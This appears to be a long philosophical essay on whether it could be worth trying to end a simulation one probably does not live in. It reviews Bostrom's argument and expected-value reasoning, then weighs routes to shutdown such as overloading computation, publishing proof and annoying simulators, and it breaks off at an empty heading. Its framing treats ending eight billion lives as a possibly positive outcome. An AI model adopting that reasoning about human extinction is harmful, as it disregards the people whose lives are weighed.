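# Whether it can be worth trying to end a simulation one is probably not in

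## The simulation hypothesis and the idea of ending a simulation

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computation that other beings run. Writers on the subject call those beings the simulators, and they call the level of reality that nobody simulates base reality. The hypothesis raises the question of whether someone should try to end a simulation she is probably not in. Suppose she thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that we live in a simulation, and thinks it would be better if the simulation stopped. She has also noticed an easy act that might stop it, perhaps by overloading the simulators' computer or giving them a reason to switch it off. If there is no simulation, the act does nothing except take up her afternoon.

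The outcome she wants is shutdown (some authors say termination), in which the simulators, or a fault in their system, stop the simulation for good. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone should want this. Many people would regard it as about the worst thing that could happen, and they would instead ask how much trouble we should take to avoid an act that might cause it.

People usually evaluate choices like this by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a driver is deciding whether to put $3 in a parking meter. The fine for not paying is $40, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that an inspector will come by. Not paying has an expected cost of 0.05 × $40 = $2, so on expected value alone she should keep her money. If the chance of an inspector is 10%, the expected fine is $4 and she should pay. Deciding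 whether to attempt a shutdown has the same structure, but every number is much harder to estimate. Of these numbers, people have written most about the probability that we live in a simulation, or *s* for short.

### The simulation argument

The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, did not argue that we live in a simulation. He argued that at least one of these three claims is true:

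- Almost no civilizations at our level survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics allows.
- Almost no posthuman civilizations run many ancestor simulations, that is, simulations of their own past or of variations on it.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument depends on how much computing power simulations would need. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second. One such computer could therefore run an ancestor simulation in one second with less than a millionth of its power. He assumes that the simulators compute brains in detail and fill in the rest of the world only where somebody looks. So if even a modest share of civilizations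 reach that stage and choose to run such simulations, simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated ones.

In slightly simplified notation, let *p* be the share of civilizations like ours that both reach the posthuman stage and want to run ancestor simulations, and let *N* be the average number of simulations each of those civilizations runs. The fraction of people like us who live in simulations is then *pN* / (*pN* + 1). *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as supposing that one population in ten creates a thousand simulated ones, which makes *pN* equal to 100 and the fraction 100/101, or about 99%. The fraction is small only if *p* is far smaller than 1/*N*. With *N* still at a thousand, a *p* of one in a million gives about 0.1% (an illustration that neither author uses). But Bostrom thinks *N* would be enormous, so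 the fraction would be small only if civilizations that run simulations were extraordinarily rare.

Bostrom's argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that minds can run on computers. Bostrom takes this as given, though he needs only the fairly weak claim that a program would have experiences if it copied the structure of a human brain in enough detail, say down to single synapses. If no program could have experiences, then we are not programs, because we do have them, and the argument fails.

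The other assumption is about how to reason when you don't know who you are. Suppose we knew that a fraction *x* of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and had no evidence about which group we belong to. Bostrom holds that each of us should then believe with probability *x* that we live in one. He calls this the bland indifference principle and illustrates it with a DNA sequence that has no visible effects. If 30% of people carry the sequence and you haven't been tested, you should believe with probability 30% that you carry it. He also points out that if most people live in simulations and everyone bets that they do, most people win.

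The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this argument in his paper *Are we living in a computer simulation?* Nothing we have observed rules out a world exactly like ours up to today in which everything turns into plum jam tomorrow, yet we rightly give such worlds almost no credence. Schwarz puts simulations in the same class, because they involve a hidden layer of reality that our ordinary methods give us no reason to believe in. If such scenarios deserve negligible credence from the start, counting simulated and unsimulated people makes no difference. He also thinks the argument undermines itself, because its premises come from the physics and computer science of our world. If our world is a simulation, it is not obvious why we should trust them about anything outside it.

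In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) responds to the charge that the simulation argument undermines itself. If we live in a simulation, one of the argument's three claims is already true, and if we don't, we can take our evidence at face value and the argument holds. That seems to me enough to save the claim that at least one of the three is true.

It leaves open how much credence a hidden layer of reality deserves. The DNA comparison doesn't settle that either, because carrying a stretch of idle DNA would not make the rest of one's evidence misleading. Schwarz admits that he is begging the question against anyone who already believes in the simulation.

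### How probable people think it is

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we spread our credence roughly evenly over the three claims, which gives about a third to living in a simulation. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), a chapter for a popular book on the *Matrix* films, he wrote that "something like 20%" would be quite reasonable. By 2025 he would say only that the hypothesis has a "substantial probability", partly because a number could suggest a precision that nobody has. His reason has hardly changed: we have no strong evidence for or against any of the three claims, so none of them should get a negligible share. The figures depend on how one divides credence without such evidence, and someone who divides it differently will get a different number.

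According to Harris in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at roughly 25%. He starts from what he calls sim blockers, which would prevent large numbers of simulated people from ever existing. Simulation might be impossible or too difficult, civilizations might die out first, or they might decide against it. If there are no sim blockers, he thinks we probably live in a simulation, so his figure depends largely on how likely the blockers are.

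Harris thinks one of them is very likely, because a civilization that cannot rule out being simulated has reason to fear that running its own simulations would get it shut down, and so will hold back. Harris gives no number and concludes only that it is premature to assign a high probability to our being simulated. The argument is weak because it requires nearly every civilization to be careful. If one civilization in a thousand ignored the danger and ran a million simulations (illustrative numbers, not Harris's), there would still be a thousand simulated populations for every real one. Harris responds to the worry about recklessness by arguing that states neglect climate change and nuclear weapons largely because they gain too little by acting alone, whereas a civilization that declines to run simulations protects itself whatever others do.

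Facal argues for a lower probability from the problem of evil, the puzzle of why a good God would allow so much suffering. People have tended over time to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. If advanced civilizations continue in that direction, they would probably care about the people in their simulations, and would then be unlikely to make a world with our diseases and earthquakes. This counts against the hypothesis only to the extent that we can guess at the simulators' morals, and Facal doesn't offer it as a refutation. In *1% Skepticism*, Eric Schwitzgebel finds the hypothesis highly improbable but still worth taking into account in practice, as Harris notes. Schwarz, as we have seen, would assign it an even lower probability.

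Physics also provides an argument against the hypothesis. Processing information takes energy, and Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates how much three kinds of simulation would need. Simulating the visible universe down to the Planck scale, the length at which current physics stops working, would take more energy than the universe contains. For a simulation of only the Earth in that detail, just loading the data would take about as much energy as converting all the stars in a globular cluster would release. The least demanding simulation leaves out detail smaller than the scale that high-energy neutrinos probe as they pass through the Earth. Storing its data would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about two minutes, but running it would still be infeasible. On Vazza's figures, even a black hole computing as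 fast as physics allows would need more than a million years to simulate one second.

Bostrom replies that this misses the point because simulators don't need to simulate the whole planet. They only need to make the world convincing to the people inside, and if a physicist builds a neutrino detector, they can make up plausible readings for it. That reply is slightly too quick to dismiss the low-resolution case, which does not simulate every quark. Still, the neutrino limit applies only if the simulators must compute what happens throughout the Earth's interior, and Vazza does not show that they must. He also restricts his conclusion to simulators whose universe has the same physics as ours, and allows that such a simulation might be possible in a very different universe. Edge and Brown (2026) have since published a commentary in the same journal; the post that announced it, *Physicists Keep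 Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, grants that the physics is impressive but denies that it affects Bostrom's basic premise. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone with our physics runs a complete copy of our world, but a much weaker reason to doubt the partial, less computationally demanding simulations that the original argument was about.

Popular articles give an even wider range of estimates. The headline of Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* puts the chances at about 50–50, while Popular Science's *Why we (probably) aren’t living in a computer simulation* reports on mathematicians who claim to have proved that we can't be living in one.

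### What "unlikely" can mean

Someone who finds 20% a bit high might put the chance that we are in a simulation at one in ten, while someone who agrees with Schwarz might put it at one in a billion, though Schwarz gives no figure. Both would say that we are probably not in a simulation, but their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred million. In the parking example, reducing the chance of an inspector by that factor would reduce the expected fine from $2 to $0.00000002.

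Keeping the probability as low as one in a billion is harder than it looks. Suppose someone deciding whether to try to end the simulation is 99% sure that Schwarz is right, and gives the remaining 1% to Bostrom's view with its 20%. Her overall probability is then at least 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 500. To get down to one in a billion, she would have to put the chance that Bostrom is right at no more than one in 200 million, which is very confident for a disputed point in philosophy. None of the authors makes this calculation. She could fairly object that the same reasoning would raise the probability of the plum jam if someone wrote a clever enough paper in its favour. There is no agreed rule for how much credence to give a strange conclusion because it has a respectable argument behind it.

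### Shutdown as a danger

This literature first discussed shutdown as a danger. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Among the sudden endings, he ranked "We're living in a simulation and it gets shut down" third in rough order of probability, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war but ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. He meant the ranking as a starting point for discussion, but he thought it would be intellectually dishonest to leave shutdown off the list until someone refuted the simulation argument.

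Bostrom also wrote that our own actions might prompt the simulators to end the simulation, or that the cause might have nothing to do with us. In the 2003 paper, he suggested that they might end it without provocation just before we became a posthuman civilization, because simulating one could take too much computing power. But if our actions could cause a shutdown by accident, someone could also cause one on purpose.

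Hardly anyone has followed up on that idea. Most later work is about how to avoid a shutdown. Preston Greene, for instance, warns against experiments that might reveal whether we live in a simulation. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run such experiments, and he also disapproves of trying to hack the simulation. He compares it to banging two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it cannot work and would be more foolish if it could. But for someone who wants the simulation to end, the only objection here is that hacking it cannot work.

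Bostrom recognized in 2002 that his list took a position on this. Discussing voluntary extinction, he remarked that if it really were better not to exist, such an ending should not count as a disaster. His definition assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Most people will grant that assumption, but some who give great weight to suffering will not, and the same definition covers a shutdown. No paper seems to be devoted to whether one should try to cause a shutdown. A few essays and forum threads discuss crashing the simulation or annoying the people who run it, but the other relevant arguments come from authors who were trying to keep it going.

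## How a small chance of being simulated and a small chance of success combine

To judge whether an attempt at shutdown is worth making, someone needs four numbers besides *s*:

- *q*, the success chance, is how much the attempt would raise the probability of shutdown if we live in a simulation. The simulation might end anyway, so only the increase counts. If the attempt made shutdown less likely, *q* would be negative.
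- *V*, the value of shutdown, is how much better shutdown would be than letting the simulation run on. It is negative if shutdown would be worse.
- *h*, the bad-response harm, is the harm to expect, if we live in a simulation, from anything other than shutdown that the simulators might do in reaction.
- *c*, the cost of trying, is what the attempt costs whether or not there is a simulation, including whatever else she could have done with the time.

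With probability 1 − *s* there is no simulation, and she simply loses *c*. With probability *s* there is one. She still pays *c*, but she can also expect a benefit of *qV* and a harm of *h*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expected gain:

(1 − *s*)(−*c*) + *s*(*qV* − *h* − *c*) = *s*(*qV* − *h*) − *c*

So on expected value alone, the attempt is worth making only if *s*(*qV* − *h*) is greater than *c*.

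No author seems to have written down the rule for combining these two chances in shutdown attempts, though it is ordinary expected value. Greene comes close to stating it in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, when he evaluates experiments that might reveal whether we live in a simulation. He compares them to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, the player has learned very little, and if it does, he dies and can't use what he learned. An experiment that finds nothing odd is also worth very little, because simulators could program any observation we make. The value of running the experiment therefore depends almost entirely on what would happen if we do live in a simulation, and Greene thinks the simulators might then end the simulation.

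The rule assumes that *s* is the same whether or not she makes the attempt, which is not always true. Greene describes a programmer who can simulate her own past life, and whose decision to do so would be evidence that she is already in such a simulation. The rule would need changing for a choice like hers.

### Multiplying by *s* only once

The overall chance that an attempt causes a shutdown is *s* × *q*, where *s* is the chance that we live in a simulation and *q* is the chance that the attempt causes a shutdown if we do. If *s* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in a billion, the overall chance is 1 in a trillion.

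People can easily confuse *q* with the overall chance. Suppose she asks a friend how likely the attempt is to work, and he says one in a trillion. He has probably already allowed for the likelihood that there is no simulation to shut down. If she multiplies his answer by *s* again, she gets one in a quadrillion, which is a thousand times too low. The error grows as *s* gets smaller, so someone who puts *s* at one in a billion and counts it twice gets a result a billion times too low. She can check by asking her friend whether he would raise his estimate if he learned for certain that we live in a simulation. If he would, he has already included *s*.

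*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on the reliability of scientific risk estimates, shows how to avoid this kind of mistake. It splits the chance that an argument is sound into the chance that its theory is adequate, the chance that its model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct if both are adequate. Each factor is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, so no uncertainty is counted twice. She could split her attempt in the same way, into the chance that there are simulators, the chance that they notice her if they exist, and the chance that they then stop the simulation because of what they noticed. The first chance is *s*, and the product of the other two is *q*.

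### Why a small *s* cannot turn a gain into a loss

In the rule, *s* multiplies everything that depends on there being simulators. A small *s* shrinks *qV* − *h* but cannot change its sign. If trying took no time, money or other resources, people who put *s* at one in ten and people who put it at one in a billion should make the same choice, based only on whether *qV* is greater than *h*. Only someone who put *s* at zero would have no reason to prefer either option.

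The claim that we probably don't live in a simulation therefore doesn't count against an attempt that requires no resources, and it doesn't justify an attempt if shutdown would be a disaster.

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik quotes a remark by Michael Vassar that follows the same logic. Vassar said that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because if you are right your actions matter a great deal. Tomasik cites this for people who suspect that they live in a simulation but could shape the distant future if they don't. For someone attempting a shutdown, the actions matter if she does live in a simulation.

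Vassar's remark leaves out what a person loses by being wrong. A man who sells his house to raise an army loses the house whether or not he is Napoleon. If an attempt requires giving up anything significant, *s* matters again, and the attempt is worth making only if *qV* − *h* is positive and *s* is greater than *c* / (*qV* − *h*). For instance, someone whose expected gain in a simulation is 1,000 times what she gives up by trying should try only if she thinks the chance that she is in one is above 1 in 1,000.

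Tomasik's calculation shows that an unlikely case can matter a great deal without settling the decision. He compares helping people and animals now with trying to influence the far future, and calculates the value of each separately for people inside and outside a simulation. He finds that even a small chance that the simulation argument is correct makes short-term help much more important than it would otherwise seem, partly because many simulated copies of us would be helping at the same time. Yet on his rough figures, trying to influence the far future is still several orders of magnitude more valuable.

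### One minute against eight billion lives

Suppose *s* is 1 in 1,000, *q* is 1 in a billion, and a shutdown would prevent one year of life for 8 billion people. For the sake of argument, count each of those life-years as one unit of badness, and set *h* to zero. (These numbers are illustrative and come from no source.) The expected gain before costs is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.008 life-years,

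or about 2.9 days. Suppose the attempt takes her one minute, which she could otherwise have spent sparing somebody one minute of equally bad life. The 2.9 days contain about 4,200 minutes, so the expected benefit is about 4,200 times the cost.

She breaks even when *s* × *q* is about 2.4 in 10^16, which is one minute divided by 8 billion years. If she keeps *s* at 1 in 1,000, *q* can fall to about 1 in 4 trillion before the minute stops being worthwhile. If she keeps *q* at 1 in a billion, *s* can fall to about 1 in 4 million. With both at those starting values, she would still waste her minute in all but one case in a trillion, and people disagree about whether anyone should act on odds like that.

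Suppose instead that the same life-years are good. *V* becomes minus 8 billion, and the attempt has an expected loss of 2.9 days of good life, plus the minute it takes. It would be a mistake even if it took no time. If she were about to do something that carried the same risk of accidental shutdown, she should be willing to give up as much as 2.9 days to avoid it. Greene argues against simulation experiments in the same way. He thinks termination would be many times worse than new knowledge would be good. He argues that even a 0.001% chance of destroying us would rule out a particle-physics experiment unless its rewards were extreme.

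Many people are unsure whether the lives in question are good or bad on balance. If she leans 60 to 40 towards thinking them bad, and measures both possibilities on the same scale, the expected gain falls to a fifth of 2.9 days, or about 14 hours. At 50–50 the expected gain is zero, and she has lost a minute for nothing. She breaks even at about 50.012% confidence that the lives are bad, so a very slight change in her view of whether life is worth living would reverse the decision.

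A bad response from the simulators could also reverse this result. If we live in a simulation, the attempt has an expected benefit of *qV*, which is 8 life-years. A one-in-a-billion chance that the simulators react by making that year twice as bad for everyone would cancel that benefit.

### Why averages mislead

The example has so far treated all simulations alike, but a simulation that runs for one evening may be much easier to end than one that runs for a million years, and ending it would change much less. If *q* and *V* differ between kinds of simulation, she has to work out *s*(*qV* − *h*) separately for each kind, using the probability that we live in a simulation of that kind, and then add up the results. She subtracts *c* only once, because she makes only one attempt.

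To see why, suppose there are only two kinds of simulation, and we are equally likely to be in either. The total *s* is still 1 in 1,000, and *h* is zero. Each kind contains 8 billion people whose lives count as bad.

| | Fragile simulations | Sturdy simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that we live in one | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Success chance (*q*) | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| Time left to run | one hour | just under two years |
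| Expected gain before costs | 29 seconds | 0 |

The average success chance is 1 in a billion and the average time left is one year, as in the earlier example, so someone who used the averages would again expect to gain 2.9 days. The real expected gain is 29 seconds, which is less than the minute the attempt takes. Using the averages gives the wrong answer because it combines the chance of ending a fragile simulation with the long future of a sturdy one.

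Multiplying the averages can also understate the expected gain. If the long simulations had the success chance of 2 in a billion and the short ones had none, the expected gain would be about 5.8 days, twice the result from the averages. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if *q* and *V* are uncorrelated across the kinds of simulation.

The simulations that are easiest to end may also have the least time left. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) sort possible simulations by purpose and guess how many times simulators would run each kind. They suggest up to thousands of runs for tricking or containing an early AI, and perhaps trillions of "singularity simulations", which replay the arrival of self-improving AI. They argue that most simulations would end once they had served their purpose, which in our case would be within tens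 to hundreds of years. A simulation run as a game could end even sooner if the players got bored. They also expect glitches to build up mainly in simulations that nobody maintains anymore.

They make an exception for simulations that reconstruct people who have died. They expect the simulators to save everyone in such a simulation and move them to an afterlife. Stopping it might be no harder than stopping any other kind, but it would not end anyone's life, so *V* would be completely different.

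How probable each kind is depends on how one counts. Pieri, in *The Simplicity Assumption and Some Implications of the Simulation Argument*, argues that simulators are more likely to run simulations that take less computation. Turchin and colleagues likewise expect short simulations that take little computation to outnumber long ones. But taking less computation does not by itself make us more likely to be in a short one. A computer that could run one simulation of a thousand years could instead run a thousand simulations of one year each. If each covered a different year, only one would include the present, the same number as if the computer had run the long simulation. (The comparison is not theirs.) We are more likely to be in a short simulation only if simulators simulate our period repeatedly. Turchin and colleagues think they would, because the development of advanced AI and the risk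 of a global catastrophe make this century especially interesting to study.

They also consider another way of counting, in which the chance of being a particular mind is proportional to the energy its computation uses. That would reduce the advantage of simulations that use little energy, though a large enough number of them could still make up for it.

Short simulations may also contain few people. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines a simulation of a single party at the turn of the millennium, planned to last one night and include only the guests and perhaps a few people visible from the building. If there were 100 guests and the party had eight hours left, a shutdown would prevent 48,000 minutes of life. Spending a minute on the attempt would be justified only if *s* × *q* were more than 1 in 48,000. If *s* were 1 in 1,000, the attempt would need a better than 2% chance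 of success.

The most probable kind of simulation may matter least to the decision. Suppose that 99% of simulations have a day left, 1% have a hundred years left, and all have the same population and are equally easy to end. The 1% then account for more than 99% of the expected gain from an attempt. Showing that most simulations are short and easy to end therefore does little to support an attempt, unless it might also work on the rare long ones.

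### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured how often simulators respond to anything, so an estimate of *q* is usually a product of several guesses, which is much less certain than any one of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example from the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations when there are so many stars. Suppose that the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect about 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. But when Sandberg and colleagues draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

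Their example also shows how little a figure of one in a billion might tell us. In nine cases out of ten, the product lies somewhere between about 1 in 3.6 trillion and 1 in 210 million, a range of about 17,000-fold. Half the time it is below about 1 in 11 billion. (These figures follow from their assumptions, but they don't give them.)

An expected-value calculation can still be right despite this spread, because the rule uses the average value of *q*, and the average of the product in this example is still exactly one in a billion. But the average stays the same only because the errors are independent and each guess is right on average. Someone who guesses at the simulators' motives may well make the same mistake at every step. Suppose she multiplies nine guesses of one in ten to get a *q* of one in a billion, and each guess is three times too high. Her result is then too high by a factor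 of 3^9, or nearly 20,000. In the example with 8 billion lives, the expected gain falls from 2.9 days to about 13 seconds, and the attempt is no longer worth spending a minute on. If each guess is three times too low instead, the expected gain rises to more than 150 years.

As with *s*, a very small estimate of *q* may rest on a mistaken argument. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. It would still be about one in a million if the report's estimate were one in a trillion, so the exact estimate barely affects the overall probability.

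"Probing the Improbable" argues that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in an argument is not too pessimistic. It cites an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Guesses about how simulators would react don't even have an established theory behind them.

Uncertainty about *q* does not imply that it is probably much higher than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise an extremely low probability estimate than to lower it, because almost any other value would be higher. This is convincing for the probability of a catastrophe, which cannot be less than zero, but *q* is the difference that an attempt makes, and it can be negative. If her picture of the simulators is wrong, the attempt might make them more interested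 in the simulation, or lead them to fix a fault that would otherwise have ended it.

Suppose she estimates *q* at one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has misunderstood the simulators. If she has, the attempt either raises or lowers the probability of shutdown by 1 in 1,000. These possibilities cancel out if they are equally likely. But if the chance of lowering it is 50.1% and the chance of raising it is 49.9%, together they reduce *q* by 2 in a billion, to about minus one in a billion. She should then expect an attempt that looked worthwhile to make shutdown slightly less likely. She needs a reason to think that a particular act would make shutdown more likely, which a more careful guess at the original one in a billion would not give her.

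## How an act inside a simulation could lead to shutdown

To have a reason to try to end a simulation, a person needs an account of how something she does inside it would lead the simulators to stop it, or their computer to fail. Several authors describe possible routes, mostly as things to avoid. People might use up the simulators' computing power, ruin what the simulators hoped to learn, or bore or annoy them. She could also ask them to stop. Each route depends on facts about the simulators that nobody inside the simulation can check.

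### Overloading the computer

Whatever a simulated computer calculates, a computer in base reality must ultimately calculate too. This is why Bostrom suggested in 2003 that simulators might stop a simulation whose people were about to become posthuman. The heaviest load would come from nested simulations, which are simulations that simulated people run. Suppose every civilization runs a thousand of them. Our simulation would then contain a thousand others, those would contain a million, and the next level down would have a billion, all on the same machine. (The thousand is an arbitrary figure.)

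Greene calls the extreme case the hanging problem. If you tried to simulate yourself working at your computer, the simulated computer would have to run its own simulation of you working at your computer, and so on, and the program would never finish. Programmers usually terminate a program that loops forever or exhausts the machine's resources, and Greene thinks simulators might do the same. He sees less danger in other kinds of heavy computing than in nested simulations, which multiply until something stops them. A giant computer that proves theorems, for example, needs a limited and in principle predictable amount of power.

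In *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf considers crashing the simulation on purpose. He compares this to a stack overflow, an error that occurs when a program needs more working memory than is available, for instance because a procedure keeps calling itself. We would build simulated worlds whose inhabitants build simulated worlds, and so on until the system crashed. Scharf's aim is to find out whether we live in a simulation, and he supposes that a quick reboot might bring us back as if nothing had happened, which would be a failure for someone who wants a shutdown.

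The plan works only if the simulators' computer cannot handle the load, the simulators faithfully compute whatever our computers do, and they respond to an overload by ending the simulation for good. Bostrom suggests that they could instead prevent a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, though he also says they might end the simulation soon after the civilization began to use that much. Scharf imagines that we might find it inexplicably impossible to build simulated universes, or that the simulators might send us data from other simulations so that we only thought we were running our own. An overloaded computer might also just slow down, and we would not notice even if one second of our time took a year to compute.

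Simulators could change the program instead of terminating it, for example by altering the laws of physics so that our simulation computers don't work, or by altering people so that they no longer want to build any. Greene argues that a researcher who wants to know how history might have gone has no use for a history with different physics or different people. This relevance problem, as Greene calls it, makes termination more attractive. It applies less to Scharf's borrowed data, which would change neither physics nor psychology.

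At present we probably couldn't overload a simulation. Turchin and colleagues give the bitcoin network as an example of computing that simulators could not easily approximate, and put it at about 10^23 operations per second in 2019. To estimate the computing needed to simulate human history, Bostrom assumes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second for each brain, or roughly 10^24 to 10^27 for 8 billion people. At the low end of that range, the network might have added about an eighth to the computing needed to simulate everyone's brain. But it would have used only one part in 10^19 of the power of Bostrom's planet-sized computer. Neither source makes these comparisons. Edge (2024), in *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis*, concludes that we can set this route aside for now because our hardware is nowhere near advanced enough.

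If simulators stop simulations at this stage, ours will reach that stage without her help. Bringing the overload forward by ten years would prevent only ten years of life, so *V* would be fairly small even if *q* were large.

### Ruining the results

The relevance problem also arises if we find out that we live in a simulation. Simulators may run an ancestor simulation to learn what would have happened if their history had gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, a researcher would need a vast number of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Someone who only wanted to experience the war would need one or a few. Greene therefore thinks we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment. If the people in a research simulation discovered that they were simulated, and this changed their history, the results would no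 longer show how an unsimulated world develops, and the simulators might stop the run. Greene makes an exception for simulations meant to study that discovery.

So someone who wanted a shutdown might look for proof and publish it. The physicist Silas Beane and two colleagues have proposed looking for traces of a grid in the highest-energy cosmic rays, since simulators might divide space into a lattice, as physicists do in their own simulations. Bostrom replies that physicists already use improved lattices that remove such traces, and that simulators would be unlikely to use a cruder method. Turchin and colleagues describe another test, which someone has carried out. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory. If that radiation were striking the simulators' machine, moving our computer would not change the error rate. But the rate fell significantly when the experimenter moved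 the computer to a shielded underground bunker.

Simulators could also defeat a much better test. Bostrom suggests that they could prevent anomalies, edit the brain of anyone who noticed one, or rerun the simulation from a saved point without the anomaly. He points out that our brains usually keep us from realizing that we are dreaming, however strange the dream.

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Don't Fear The Simulators*, argues that Greene's worry requires simulators who are extremely attentive but incompetent. To react as soon as we discover the truth, they would need a monitor that follows everything we do. But such a monitor would detect the experiment in advance, because people discuss these experiments in the New York Times, and it could fake the result. The simulators have presumably also run many other worlds in which somebody tried the same experiment, so they had plenty of chances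 to fix the problem.

Faking the result would not ruin their research either. In base reality, an experiment that looks for signs of simulation finds no genuine ones, so a faked negative result makes our history more like an unsimulated one, whereas a limit on our computing power makes it less so. Researchers who want their simulation to be relevant to base reality have a good reason to hide the evidence and carry on, so discovery is less likely to lead to shutdown than Greene's argument suggests.

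Simulators who pay no attention are no easier to provoke. A reader who commented on Alexander's essay had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them. He imagines our simulator as another student, who looks at the output a day or two after the run ends. She might well discard our world, but not because of anything we had discovered, unless she had set up an automatic check.

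Critics of Greene also doubt that discovering we live in a simulation would change history very much. People would still have careers, wars and a climate to deal with, and many already believe that some agent created the world. The critics add that scientists in base reality could mistakenly become convinced that they live in a simulation. Simulators could therefore learn something about unsimulated worlds even from a simulation in which everyone believed they were simulated.

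### Boring them, annoying them or asking them to stop

If the simulators are running our world for fun, they might stop when it is no longer fun. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, gives the example of a simulated party that might end early if the guest from the future got bored, so the simulated guests should make sure that everyone has a good time. He also recommends keeping famous people happy, because visitors from the future may prefer to play someone famous. A person who wanted a shutdown could do the opposite by being dull around famous people.

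But a bored visitor might go somewhere else without ending the simulation. In Hanson's example, if the visitor finds the party dull and leaves to wander around the city, the simulators may erase the other guests and simulate the people in the street instead.

*Deliberately trying to annoy simulators?*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, discusses how to make oneself as hard to simulate as possible. Participants suggest standing in doorways, because video-game characters struggle to get around obstacles, and designing cities with bad routes through crowded areas. Another suggestion comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character takes a very long shower and watches the trickles of water closely, because turbulent water takes far more computing to simulate than solid objects do.

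Others in the thread reply that steering people around a doorway is trivial compared with simulating their minds, and that simulators could make up water that looked right. Even if her close attention doubled the computation needed to simulate her, it would add only about one part in 8 billion to the computation needed to simulate everyone, though nobody in the thread makes this calculation. A more promising suggestion is to do something very hard to compute that bears on the question the simulation exists to answer, since the simulators can't just make up that part. She would first have to work out what that question is.

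A person could ask the simulators to end the simulation in a moment, but this would work only if they noticed the request, understood it and cared what she wants. The monitor that Alexander describes would certainly notice. But Bostrom supposes that simulators could easily read our mental states, in which case they would already know what she wants. Asking aloud would then make a difference only if they treated a request differently from a wish, as a doctor treats a patient's stated consent differently from an unspoken wish for treatment. If they care what people inside want, they would also have to consider the many who want to go on living. She would also not be the first to ask, since the Didache, an early Christian manual, contains a prayer for this world to pass away.

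Alexander adds that, whatever the route, simulators with a reason to keep us going would probably not stop over any nuisance we could cause. A small nuisance is likely to matter only to simulators who are already close to stopping, and their simulation might end soon anyway.

### How an attempt could backfire

Each of these acts might also make shutdown less likely, which would make *q* negative. The critics of Greene describe one way this could happen. Simulators may live in a simulation themselves. If there are three levels of reality and we are equally likely to be on either of the two simulated ones, there is a 50% chance that our simulators are simulated too. The critics give only this figure, but with eleven levels the chance would be 90%. Simulators who suspected they were simulated would be very interested in what happens when a civilization discovers that it is, and might terminate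 simulations in which this discovery seems unlikely. Publishing proof that we are simulated would save a simulation run by such simulators. Giving each simulated level the same probability is a guess, but the argument works as long as enough simulators have this interest.

Trying to convince more people that we live in a simulation could also make shutdown either more or less likely. Hanson notes that if many people in the simulators' own history thought they were probably simulated, too few believers might be as much of a problem as too many. In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, a 2001 message to a mailing list, he adds that simulators studying their own history would not want us to have proof, because their ancestors had none. A campaign might therefore move the number of believers closer to or further from the historical number, which nobody inside the simulation knows.

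Simulators might even welcome nested simulations. In the same mailing-list discussion, Robert Bradbury suggested that they might want to see how civilizations cope with very advanced technology, and so might let those civilizations run through the stage at which they create simulations of their own. Greene expects simulators to stop at that stage, but simulators with this aim would want to keep watching.

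In *A Survival Guide for Living in the Simulation*, Whitnall lists five possible purposes for running a simulation and thinks that widespread discovery of the simulation would almost certainly jeopardize three of them. He does not say how likely each purpose is, so these numbers don't imply a 60% chance that discovery would lead to shutdown. He adds that the simulators might have created our world to see how we react when we find out.

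An attempt might also make the simulation more entertaining, which could give the simulators a reason to keep it running. Hanson advises people who want to stay in a simulation to be funny, outrageous, strange or heroic, and a woman who tries to end the universe by staring at her shower fits that description. She could be less conspicuous, but then the simulators would be less likely to respond at all.

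### Which causes are most likely

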